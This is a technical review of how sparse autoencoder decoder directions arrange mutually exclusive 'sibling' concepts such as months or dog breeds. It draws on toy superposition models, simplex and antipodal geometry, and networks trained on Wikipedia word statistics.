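# Decoder geometry of sibling latents in sparse autoencoders

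## Sibling concepts, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to split the internal activity of a larger network into interpretable parts. Each part, or *latent*, has a direction, which is the vector it adds to the total when it is active. Many latents represent mutually exclusive concepts of the same kind, such as dog breeds, months or countries. The directions of these latents might point away from one another, cluster together or form a more regular pattern, and theories of how networks store concepts give reasons to expect more than one of these arrangements.

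### Features as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector. In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), this vector had 512 entries, one per neuron. The entries are hard to interpret individually. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

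Much of the field therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis, on which a property of the input corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, whether or not that direction lines up with a neuron. A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent. It can be as narrow as "this token is the word cat", an example from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, take this as their definition of a linear representation:

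$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its value, which is zero when the feature is absent. The vector is a linear function of these values, but the values may depend on the text in complicated ways.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. One can read a feature's value from $h$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction. This is exact if all the feature directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. But a space of *m* dimensions has at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions, and language models appear to represent many more features than that. In *superposition*, a model represents more features than there are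 dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular. This causes *interference*, where the readout of one feature also picks up others.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through an example with three features in two dimensions. The features have unit directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart, so every pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the activation vector is (1, 0) and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be zero, and a ReLU corrects them by replacing negative numbers with zero. If the second feature is also active with value 1, the vector becomes (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts become 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active features are read at half their true value. If all three are active with value 1, their directions cancel and the activation vector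 is zero, the same as when no features are active.

Positive cosines cause a different problem, because a ReLU doesn't remove the false readings they produce. If the first two directions were 60° apart, the first feature alone would produce a reading of 0.5 on the second. A negative bias could remove this false reading, but it would also shrink the true ones.

Elhage and colleagues point out that negative interference is harmless as long as only one feature is active at a time. *Mutually exclusive* features, which are never active on the same input, always meet that condition among themselves. A network short of dimensions is therefore expected to give them negative cosines. Two features would form an *antipodal pair*, with a cosine close to −1, and *K* features would form a *simplex*, which is *K* equally long vectors with every pairwise cosine equal to −1/(*K*−1), like the triangle above.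 Large networks are less constrained than the plane. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016 (one over the square root of the dimension), so nearly perpendicular directions are easy to find.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

In a toy model the directions are there to inspect. In a trained language model nobody knows them in advance, and researchers have to estimate them from activations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes this as an instance of dictionary learning: finding a long list of vectors such that a few of them, suitably weighted, add up to each data point. A sparse autoencoder does it approximately, in two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into latent activations, and the decoder turns those back into an estimate of *x*:

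$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\rm enc}(x-b)+b_{\rm enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Row *i* of $W_{\rm enc}$ is the *encoder direction* of latent *i*, and with the bias it determines when the latent becomes active. The vector $d_i$ is the latent's *decoder direction*. Because of the ReLU, activations are never negative: a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but cannot subtract it. Training minimises

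$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x), \qquad \text{with every } \|d_i\| = 1$$

averaged over a large sample of tokens. The first term rewards accuracy. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of activation, so that most latents stay at zero. Without the condition on length, training could dodge the charge by halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, close the same loophole by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the two versions have the same optimal solutions up to rescaling, so the choice between them should not matter for cosines.

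A common alternative, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and instead keeps the *k* largest latent activations on each token, setting the rest to zero. The version in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) uses reconstruction error as its only loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity for TopK than for the ReLU design. With TopK, whether a latent stays active also depends on how strong the others are, as *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) notes of its own autoencoder, which keeps 64 latents per token.

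Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder, trained on the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million latents. Its *L0*, the average number of latents active per input, was below 300. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the decoder directions may miss as much as a third of it.

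Both of those papers call the latents "features". Latents and features need separate names here, because a latent may match one feature of the network, a blend of several, or none. Bricken and colleagues found a large group of latents that were active extremely rarely, which they considered an artefact of training.

Studies of geometry usually compare decoder directions because the decoder direction is what a latent contributes to the reconstruction. The encoder direction must also distinguish the latent's own inputs from similar ones. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text (data written out as letters and digits) whose decoder directions were very similar, but whose encoder directions tilted away from each other, which reduced false activations. Encoder cosines would therefore tend to understate how close related latents are. In a comment published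 with the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports a median cosine of only 0.5 between the encoder and decoder directions of the same latent in an autoencoder he trained. He argues that the decoder approximates the "true" direction of the feature regardless of interference. His measurement shows that the two directions differ, but his claim that the decoder is the faithful one rests on its function and needs testing where the true directions are known.

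### Exclusive on a token, together in a passage

*Sibling concepts* share a parent concept, and at most one of them applies at a time. *Sibling latents* are latents that represent sibling concepts. For example, Templeton and colleagues found separate latents for Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland. Elhage and colleagues generate synthetic data with an idealised version of sibling concepts, in which all the features in a set are zero with some fixed probability, and otherwise exactly one of them, chosen at random, is active.

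In real text, "at a time" can refer to a single token or to a longer passage. A single token can't be both "January" and "February", but texts that mention January often mention February too. Prieto and colleagues cut Wikipedia text into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and counted a word as present if it occurred anywhere in the chunk. By that count, January co-occurs more with February and December than with August. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) find that, after adjusting for how common each name is, the rate at which two months share a stretch of text depends only on the interval between them.

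So the same two words can avoid each other at one scale of text and occur together at another, and both scales matter for an autoencoder. It trains on one activation vector per token, and its sparsity penalty applies to each token separately. But the language model carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the vector at "February" may hold a good deal about the surrounding passage. Many of the country latents are active on descriptions of a country as well as on its name. One of the top examples for the Belgium latent compares the languages of Belgium and the Netherlands, and the latents for both countries could well be active on text like that. Even when two concepts exclude each other, the latents named after them may still be active together, so this has to be checked.

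### How little exclusion shows in correlations

Even perfect exclusion on tokens leaves a surprisingly faint statistical trace. Take two features that are either on or off, each on with probability *p*, and never on together. The average of their product is 0, so their covariance is 0 − *p*² = −*p*². Each has variance *p*(1−*p*). Dividing gives the correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{-p^2}{p(1-p)} = -\frac{p}{1-p}$$

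At *p* = 0.01 this is about −0.01. Most features are rarer than that, since the latents that Bricken and colleagues studied were typically active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. Two independent features that are each active on one token in 100,000 would both be active on one token in 10 billion. A training set of 8 billion activation vectors would therefore contain, on average, fewer than one coincidence for an independent pair and none for an exclusive pair. In practice, one cannot use the data to distinguish rare siblings from rare unrelated features.

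Among tokens where the parent concept applies, the correlation between siblings is different. Suppose that exactly one of *K* equally likely children is active on each such token. Each child is then active with probability 1/*K*, and the same formula gives a correlation of −1/(*K*−1).

| Tokens considered | Chance that each sibling is active | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| All | 0.01 | −0.010 |
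| Parent active, 2 children | 0.5 | −1 |
| Parent active, 3 children | 0.333 | −0.5 |
| Parent active, 12 children | 0.083 | −0.091 |
| Parent active, 100 children | 0.01 | −0.010 |

No set of *K* variables can have a common correlation below −1/(*K*−1), because the variance of their sum would then be negative. Siblings under an active parent sit exactly on that floor, since their sum is always 1. When some children are commoner than others, the correlation between two of them is

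$$-\sqrt{\frac{p_i\,p_j}{(1-p_i)(1-p_j)}}$$

which makes it weakest between the rare ones.

Correlations across passages can easily outweigh effects of this size. If January and February each occur in 1% of passages, and a fifth of the passages with one also contain the other, their correlation across passages is about +0.19, nearly twenty times the size of the token-level figure and opposite in sign.

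The arithmetic weakens the case for finding siblings opposite each other. An antipodal pair of independent features fails only when both are active, which happens with probability *p*². Pairing a feature with a sibling instead of an unrelated rare feature therefore lowers the probability of failure by at most *p*². Measurements are also limited in what they could show, because the correlation −1/(*K*−1) is also the cosine in a simplex, and it approaches zero as *K* grows. Twelve months in a perfect simplex would have cosines of −0.09, while a hundred dog breeds would have cosines of −0.01, smaller in magnitude than the typical chance value in 4,096 dimensions.

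### Which geometry, and whose

Sibling latents may not show the geometry that toy models suggest. Templeton and colleagues observed that more closely related concepts tend to have closer decoder directions, which would put siblings close together, at positive cosines.

The two expectations can both hold, depending on which cosine is measured. The *raw cosine* compares the decoder directions themselves, and the *centred cosine* compares them after subtracting the mean of the sibling group. Suppose that each of 12 month directions is the sum of a shared "month" part and an individual part, that the two parts are perpendicular and equally long, and that the individual parts form a simplex. The raw cosines are then all +0.45 and the centred ones all −0.09. However, any *K* vectors that have equal lengths and sum to zero have an average pairwise cosine of exactly −1/(*K*−1), so a negative average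 after centring is not evidence of how the directions were arranged. The spread of the individual pairs' cosines around that average can be informative.

Four directions *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* may also have *parallelogram structure*, where *b* − *a* approximately equals *d* − *c*, so both pairs differ by roughly the same vector. The standard example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" roughly equals "queen" minus "woman".

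Dorrell asks whether strange behaviour in an autoencoder reflects the neural network or a distortion that the autoencoder imposes. The same question applies to the geometry of sibling latents, and accurate reconstruction does not settle it. Suppose the activation for a dog of some breed is the sum of a "dog" vector and a breed vector, and that the "dog" vector and all the breed vectors have equal length and are mutually perpendicular. One dictionary has a latent for "dog" and one for each breed, and the cosine between any two breed latents is 0. Another has only breed latents, each pointing along the sum of the "dog" vector and its breed vector, so the cosine between any two is 0.5. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly. The second is an extreme case of *absorption*, in which a child latent's direction includes the parent's content and the parent latent does not activate on that child's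 inputs.

The text itself is another possible source. Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on a transformer with random weights and still obtained many latents that respond cleanly to a single token. They say this is consistent with dictionary learning picking up features of the dataset rather than the transformer's representations.

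## What toy networks predict for mutually exclusive features

The idea that sibling features should point away from one another goes back to a few small experiments by Elhage and colleagues. To test whether a network could store more features than it has dimensions, they built one whose features they had chosen and could look up in its weights.

### A network with known features

The input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one per feature. The network compresses it to *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover the original list:

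$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature *i*. The output for feature *i* is the dot product of *h* with $W_i$, plus a bias $b_i$, passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighting each feature by an "importance" $I_i$. Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the *m* most important features.

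In the basic data, each feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Elhage and colleagues also generate two kinds of linked features. In a correlated set, a single draw determines whether all the features are zero or all are active, and each active feature then gets its own value. In an anticorrelated set, the features are mutually exclusive, so they are the idealised siblings of the previous section.

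Suppose that only one feature is active, with value 1. Summed over the choice of that feature, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

The first sum measures how poorly the network reconstructs the active feature, and the second measures nonzero outputs for the inactive ones. When biases are zero or negative, a negative dot product adds nothing to the second sum. For independent features, the loss has further terms from inputs with several active features. If all the features belong to one mutually exclusive set, such inputs never occur. The loss then consists of these two sums, averaged over the possible values of the active feature, plus a penalty on positive biases, which produce nonzero outputs when no feature is active.

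### What training produced

Elhage and colleagues use "order of preferences" to describe the arrangements that training tends to reach. Correlated features end up perpendicular if there is room. With less room they end up close together, and with still less they merge into a single direction. Anticorrelated features tend to interfere with each other. Training favors negative interference between them, and antipodal pairs most of all.

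The experiments behind this list are very small. With two pairs of features in two dimensions, correlated partners became perpendicular and anticorrelated partners became opposite. Three correlated pairs in two dimensions formed a hexagon with partners side by side. The partners in each pair stayed distinct when features were active on up to about 5% of inputs, but had merged in all three pairs by about 25%. In a larger run, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so the interference was between the sets.

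In the anticorrelated experiment, mutual exclusion influences which features end up opposite each other. It does not explain why antipodal pairs form at all, since independent features also form them when dimensions are scarce. When a network has to put features opposite each other, exclusive features are the best ones to pair. A run with two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions is consistent with this. The six directions often formed an octahedron in which each feature sat opposite a member of the other set.

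That is weaker than saying that exclusive features repel each other. Perpendicular siblings also produce no false readings, so they do just as well as opposite ones when there are enough dimensions. Elhage and colleagues include this condition in their summary, writing that anticorrelated features share a subspace "when superposition is necessary". Their demonstration also uses sets of only two features, while most families of sibling concepts are larger.

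### Two exclusive features in one dimension

The simplest antipodal arrangement has two features in one dimension. With weights +1 and −1 and zero biases, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*).

| Input | *h* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |

The network recovers the first two inputs exactly. On the third, both readings are too low by 0.5, the smaller of the two input values. No decoder could recover both this input and (0.3, 0), because they produce the same *h*. If the features are mutually exclusive, the third input never occurs and the loss is zero.

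For comparison, Shi and colleagues work out the case of two independent binary features, each on with probability *p*. The antipodal arrangement has an expected squared error of 2*p*². Storing one feature and always reading the other as zero has an error of *p*, so the antipodal arrangement is better only when *p* is below one half. They also show that the ReLU is essential, because the best linear readout of *h* recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. For an exclusive pair, the same calculation gives a fraction of 1/(2(1−*p*)), which is 0.505 at *p* = 0.01, so exclusion hardly helps a linear readout.

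Even in this tiny network, independent features can end up pointing the same way. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, the DeepMind researcher Tom McGrath finds the exact solution for the network without biases. When both features are important and often active, the loss is lowest when both have a weight of about 0.71. This is never the best solution for mutually exclusive features, because weights of +1 and −1 bring their loss to zero.

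*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference from simultaneous interference. Alternating interference makes it hard to tell that feature A is present and feature B is not, while simultaneous interference makes it hard to read both correctly when both are present. Toy models tolerate a good deal of alternating interference but avoid simultaneous interference, which mutually exclusive features never cause because they are never present together. The paper concludes that exclusive features, such as particular short sequences of words, are well suited to superposition. Anthropic's *superposition memorization and double descent* applies the same reasoning to memorised training examples, and finds that toy models trained on small datasets store individual data points in superposition instead of features. Both arguments concern whether exclusive items can share dimensions,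 and neither determines the sign of the cosines between them.

### A floor under the average cosine

Three or more directions cannot all be opposite one another. For *K* vectors $u_i$ of length 1, the squared length of their sum cannot be negative:

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2 = K + \sum_{i\neq j} u_i\cdot u_j$$

The last sum has *K*(*K*−1) terms, so the average cosine is at least −1/(*K*−1). *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames* (Fickus, Jasper and colleagues, 2017) uses this argument to show that the *largest* cosine is also at least −1/(*K*−1), and that only a simplex attains this value.

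The average pairwise cosine is less informative than the largest, because the average reaches its minimum whenever the vectors sum to zero. The four vectors from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners have six pairwise cosines of −1/3. Two perpendicular antipodal pairs have two cosines of −1 and four of 0, which also average −1/3.

A simplex of *K* directions occupies *K*−1 dimensions, just one fewer than *K* perpendicular features would. Elhage and colleagues call this the "minimal possible superposition". Antipodal pairs occupy only *K*/2 dimensions. Twelve months would need 11 dimensions as a simplex and 6 as antipodal pairs, so a network that is seriously short of dimensions gains much more from pairs. Fickus and colleagues review another result, which shows that below *K*−1 dimensions at least two siblings must have a cosine of zero or more with each other. Strong compression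 therefore prevents the siblings from all having negative cosines with one another, even though compression is what makes negative cosines useful.

In large families these cosines are too small to stand out in single pairs, but they can be detectable in a group average. Fifty siblings in a perfect simplex have pairwise cosines of about −0.02, while the cosines of random pairs in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.036. The 50 siblings make 1,225 pairs, and the average cosine of that many random pairs has a standard deviation of only about 0.001. A group average of −0.02 would therefore stand out, provided unrelated groups of directions average close to zero.

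### Exclusive features at positive cosines

Exclusion makes negative cosines harmless, but it can make positive cosines harmless too. Take exclusive features that are either 0 or 1, and give every direction the same squared length *s*. To read an active feature correctly, the network needs *s* + *b* = 1, so the bias is *b* = 1 − *s*. The reading on an inactive feature, whose direction has cosine *c* with the active one, is then

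$$\mathrm{ReLU}(sc + 1 - s)$$

This is zero whenever *c* is at most 1 − 1/*s*. The cosines must therefore be zero or negative when *s* = 1, but can be as high as 0.5 when *s* = 2. A longer direction increases the reading on both the active feature and its neighbours, and a more negative bias removes the reading on the neighbours.

For example, *K* exclusive features can sit evenly spaced on a circle, using only two dimensions. The highest cosine is the one between neighbours, which sets the squared length required:

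| Features on the circle | Cosine between neighbours | Squared length needed | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| 50 | 0.992 | 127 | −126 |

All of these have zero loss, including on the empty input. The construction works for any set of distinct directions, not just those on a circle, because their highest cosine is below 1 and some finite length is therefore enough to give zero loss. For example, a tight cluster in which all the siblings have cosines of 0.9 works with a squared length of 10. For on/off features, exclusion therefore rules out identical directions but places no other limit on the cosines.

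Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, is one other factor that could determine which of these solutions a network learns. Arranging twelve months on a circle takes a total squared length of about 90, compared with 12 for a simplex or for antipodal pairs, so weight decay would disfavor this circle unless dimensions were very scarce.

The geometry also depends on whether the activations are graded. If an active feature can take any value *v* between 0 and 1, the network must satisfy *sv* + *b* = *v* for every *v*, which requires *s* = 1 and *b* = 0. Exact recovery is then possible only if every cosine is zero or negative. At most 2*m* directions in *m* dimensions can meet this condition, and *m* perpendicular antipodal pairs reach that limit. With more exclusive features than that, the network has to drop some of them or accept errors.

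Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied this choice in the same ReLU model. Each input had exactly one active feature, with a random value between 0 and 1, so all the features were mutually exclusive. They proved that, in two dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero and training may settle or stall.

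With six features, a square stores four of them perfectly and drops two. Each dropped feature adds an average loss of 1/3 when it is active, which is a sixth of the time, so the total loss is 2 × 1/6 × 1/3, or about 0.111. A pentagon that drops one feature has a loss of 0.069, and a hexagon that stores all six has a loss of 0.048. The hexagon has the lowest loss of the three even though its neighbouring features have cosines of +0.5.

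The hexagon's directions have length 1.32 and its biases are −0.62, so it uses the same mechanism as the circle of on/off features, but imperfectly. A feature with value 1 is read as 1.13 and causes a false reading of 0.25 on each neighbour. Features with values below about 0.35 are read as zero. These errors are the tradeoff for storing all six features.

Training may not find the hexagon even when it has the lower loss. Chen and colleagues sampled weights in proportion to how well they explained a training set, and the hexagon became more common than the pentagon at around 600 to 700 examples. In ordinary gradient training, they never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon. Elhage and colleagues also note that their networks do not arrange six independent features as a hexagon. The arrangement a network ends up with may therefore depend as much on where training gets stuck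 as on which arrangement is best.

### Siblings that share a parent

In these toy networks each sibling is a separate feature, and nothing represents what the siblings have in common. A language model may well need to represent the parent "dog" as well as the child "beagle". Elhage and colleagues did not train networks on parents and children, but their findings suggest that a parent should be perpendicular to its children if there are enough dimensions, because it is active whenever one of them is and is therefore positively correlated with each. The findings also suggest that the children should have negative cosines with one another if there are too few dimensions, because they are mutually exclusive.

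Let *p* be the direction of the parent and $r_i$ the individual direction of child *i*, all of length 1. Each $r_i$ is perpendicular to *p*, and the $r_i$ form a simplex. If α is the strength of the individual part relative to the shared part, the whole contribution of child *i* is

$$d_i = p + \alpha r_i$$

Two such vectors have the dot product 1 − α²/(*K*−1), since *p* contributes 1 and the individual parts contribute α² times the simplex cosine. Each has a squared length of 1 + α². The raw cosine between siblings is therefore

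$$\cos(d_i,d_j)=\frac{1-\alpha^2/(K-1)}{1+\alpha^2}$$

| α | Raw cosine, 5 siblings | Raw cosine, 50 siblings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | −0.125 | 0.08 |
| *p* removed | −0.25 | −0.02 |

The raw cosine is negative only if α exceeds √(*K*−1), so the individual part must be more than twice as long as the shared part for 5 siblings, and more than seven times as long for 50. Siblings in a large family with any substantial shared part will therefore have positive raw cosines, even if their individual parts are as far apart as possible.

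Centred cosines cannot show whether the individual parts form a simplex. The previous section's warning about the average of these cosines also applies to their spread here, because subtracting the group mean would produce a perfect simplex even if the individual parts were perpendicular. An estimate of *p* that doesn't come from the siblings could distinguish the two cases, because subtracting it would leave cosines of −1/(*K*−1) if the parts form a simplex and 0 if they are perpendicular.

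### Two exclusive sets and their combinations

A network usually has to store many families at once. In their larger toy networks, Elhage and colleagues saw features divide into small groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with members of its own group. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) explain this with a measure of how much of a dimension each feature occupies. It is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all others, 1/2 for a member of an antipodal pair and 2/3 for a corner of a triangle. The sum of these fractions cannot exceed the number of dimensions, *m*, and it came close to that limit in 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each.

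Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the total is exactly *m*, the features must divide into groups in perpendicular subspaces. Each group forms a *tight frame*, whose directions cover the subspace evenly. A group with one more member than its subspace has dimensions must be a simplex. The match was weakest for very sparse features, a few of which spread across several subspaces. The features in these runs were independent, so the result explains why groups form but not which features belong together. The experiments on anticorrelated features suggest that siblings would share a group.

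The paper's illustration has this form. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an antipodal pair along a perpendicular line. Suppose that someone makes a throw and tosses a coin at the same time. Writing $x_i$ for the direction of the throw and $y_j$ for that of the coin, the activation vector is $x_i + y_j$. Changing heads to tails has the same effect whatever the throw:

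$$(x_{\text{rock}}+y_{\text{heads}})-(x_{\text{rock}}+y_{\text{tails}}) = y_{\text{heads}}-y_{\text{tails}} = (x_{\text{paper}}+y_{\text{heads}})-(x_{\text{paper}}+y_{\text{tails}})$$

The four combinations form an exact parallelogram, and all six form a triangular prism. This follows only from the fact that the contributions add up, so it holds with or without superposition and for any directions, not just the triangle and the antipodal pair. Because the parallelogram consists of directions for combinations, it would appear among the decoder directions of an autoencoder with six latents, one for each combination, but not of one with five latents, one for each throw and each side of the coin.

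The six combinations also exclude one another, so a network could have treated them as a single exclusive set. A simplex of six directions needs five dimensions, while the prism needs only three. The gap grows with the size of the sets. For four shapes and four colours, an example that Elhage and colleagues take from neuroscience, two simplexes need six dimensions, while a single simplex of sixteen combinations needs fifteen. The single simplex would contain no parallelograms, because the difference between any two of its corners is perpendicular to the difference between any two others.

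The average cosine does not distinguish the prism from the simplex. If $x_i$ and $y_j$ all have length 1, two combinations in the prism have a cosine of 0.25 if they share the coin, 0 if they share the throw and −0.75 if they share neither. The average is −0.2, the same as in a simplex with six vertices. The two shapes differ in the spread of the cosines and in which pairs have the high ones.

### How much comes from the 2022 paper

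The predictions in this section rest on different assumptions, and only some of them appear in the paper by Elhage and colleagues.

| Arrangement of siblings | Assumptions besides exclusion | Place in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pairs | Too few dimensions | Stated, and shown for exclusive sets of two |
| Simplex | *K*−1 dimensions for *K* siblings, and siblings that are equally common and important | Shown for independent features, as triangles and tetrahedra; not tested on larger exclusive sets |
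| Circle or cluster with positive cosines | Long directions and negative biases, with on/off values or some tolerance for error | Not derived for exclusive features; pentagons of independent features use the same mechanism |
| Positive raw cosines over a simplex | A shared parent direction included in each sibling's direction | Absent |
| Parallelograms | Two attributes that contribute additively, and a direction for each combination | Mentioned only as a known property of word vectors |

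Even the predictions the paper does make depend on details of the model. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are at least partly specific to their toy network, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a quadratic objective tends to put features in one large block, whereas the ReLU model forms small polygons and polyhedra. The toy data are also artificial, because they have no equivalent of months, which don't occur together on a single token but do appear in the same passages. In toy networks trained on real word statistics, Prieto and colleagues found clusters and circles of related words.

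## Toy networks trained on realistic word and class statistics

Sibling words in real text often appear in the same passage, unlike the mutually exclusive features in the toy data of Elhage and colleagues. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia text and found that related words often get similar directions.

### A network that reconstructs bags of words

Prieto and colleagues used text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. They turned each chunk of 20 lines or paragraphs into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones marking which words appear, regardless of order or count. The training data consisted of about 1.6 million of these lists. Each word is a feature, so the features are known exactly, as in a toy model, but their correlations come from real text.

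The network is the ReLU model from the previous section, which here compresses the list *f* to *m* numbers and reconstructs it. Its weights are *tied*, which means that the same vector $w_i$ adds word *i* to the compressed vector and reads it out again. The output for word *i* is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the signal from the word itself, and the sum is the interference from the other words in the chunk. This interference is noise when features are independent. When features are correlated, the other words carry information about word *i*, so the interference can move the output towards the correct value. Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*.

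A network with one dimension can correctly reconstruct two words that always occur together. If both words have a weight of about 0.71, each word's output is 1 when the words are present, with 0.5 coming from the word itself and 0.5 from interference by the other word. Both outputs are 0 when the words are absent.

The same can happen with many words if their covariance matrix has low rank, meaning that all the values vary along only a few directions. The best linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU, projects the data onto its first *m* principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. If the data vary along at most *m* directions, this projection loses nothing. With values measured from their averages, the interference on word *i* is then

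$$(1-\|w_i\|^2)\, f_i$$

which is exactly the part that the signal leaves out.

For example, suppose the values of twelve months follow a single wave around the year, peaking at one month and reaching their lowest point at the opposite one. These data vary along two directions, and the best two-dimensional network places the months on a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. One sixth of each month's output comes from its own input and the other five sixths from interference. The total squared length is 2, compared with about 90 for the circle of mutually exclusive on/off months in the previous section. Positive cosines between neighbouring months therefore require much longer vectors when the months exclude each other than when they tend to occur together.

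In general, the projection has a total squared length of *m*, whereas a network that relies on the ReLU to remove interference needs a total of about 1 per stored feature. Weight decay should therefore favour the projection, especially when *m* is small. The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, so some of the interference still causes errors. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress part of it, and one network can use both mechanisms.

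### From a circle to opposite pairs

Prieto and colleagues first tried this on 12 artificial months. For each sample they picked a point on the yearly circle and activated each month at random, with high probability near that point and very low probability on the opposite side of the circle. The default settings in their appendix imply that about four months are active at a time. Neighbouring months are both active in about a quarter of the samples, and opposite months in about one in 200.

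With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same circle as a linear autoencoder. With six to ten dimensions, it formed antipodal pairs of anticorrelated months, a preference Elhage and colleagues had reported. As the number of dimensions approached twelve, the months became perpendicular and the circle disappeared. Twelve features need at least six dimensions to form perpendicular antipodal pairs, which may explain why the switch happens at six. The correlations in the data stayed the same, so the number of dimensions alone determined whether neighbouring months had positive cosines.

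### Clusters and circles in Wikipedia text

In a network with 200 dimensions trained on the Wikipedia data, the word directions formed clusters of verbs, proper names, sports terms and other categories. Within the science cluster, words from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology occupied separate areas. The clusters were weaker in a network with 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as the argument about squared lengths predicts. They plotted the directions with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together. The plots show which words are near each other but not the cosines between siblings.

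In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when plotted along their first two principal components. The same analysis of the raw data also gives a circle. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean, so the circle describes the centred directions and does not determine the cosines between the uncentred ones.

Prieto and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to recover the months. It reached an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, although no two months were perpendicular. A linear decoder could not recover twelve words this well from two dimensions when their occurrences are only loosely correlated, so the circle is probably the largest component of an arrangement that uses many more dimensions. In wider networks the months became nearly perpendicular, while the first ten Roman numerals still had an ordered structure.

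The word "Christmas" shows how interference and filtering can work together. When it is the only word in the input, the network's output for it is 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" raise the output, and interference improves the output in 81% of the validation chunks that contain "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel. When context that would raise the output occurs without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias keep the output low.

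A linear decoder is enough for only a minority of words. In a network with 800 dimensions, it could recover the 522 most frequent words to the required standard, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU. Words that the network stores badly, with an R² below 0.3, still cluster by topic, so a meaningful position among related words doesn't guarantee that the network can recover the word.

### Shared passages and shared companions

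The siblings in these data cluster because they occur in the same chunks, even though they exclude each other on single tokens.

If each sample were a single token, no two words would ever be active together, so any interference from "February" on "January" would be an error. Ignoring the bias, the best linear autoencoder would store the *m* most frequent words along perpendicular directions and drop the rest, so there would be no clusters. Consistent with this argument, Prieto and colleagues found that as they enlarged the chunks, fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU network's output.

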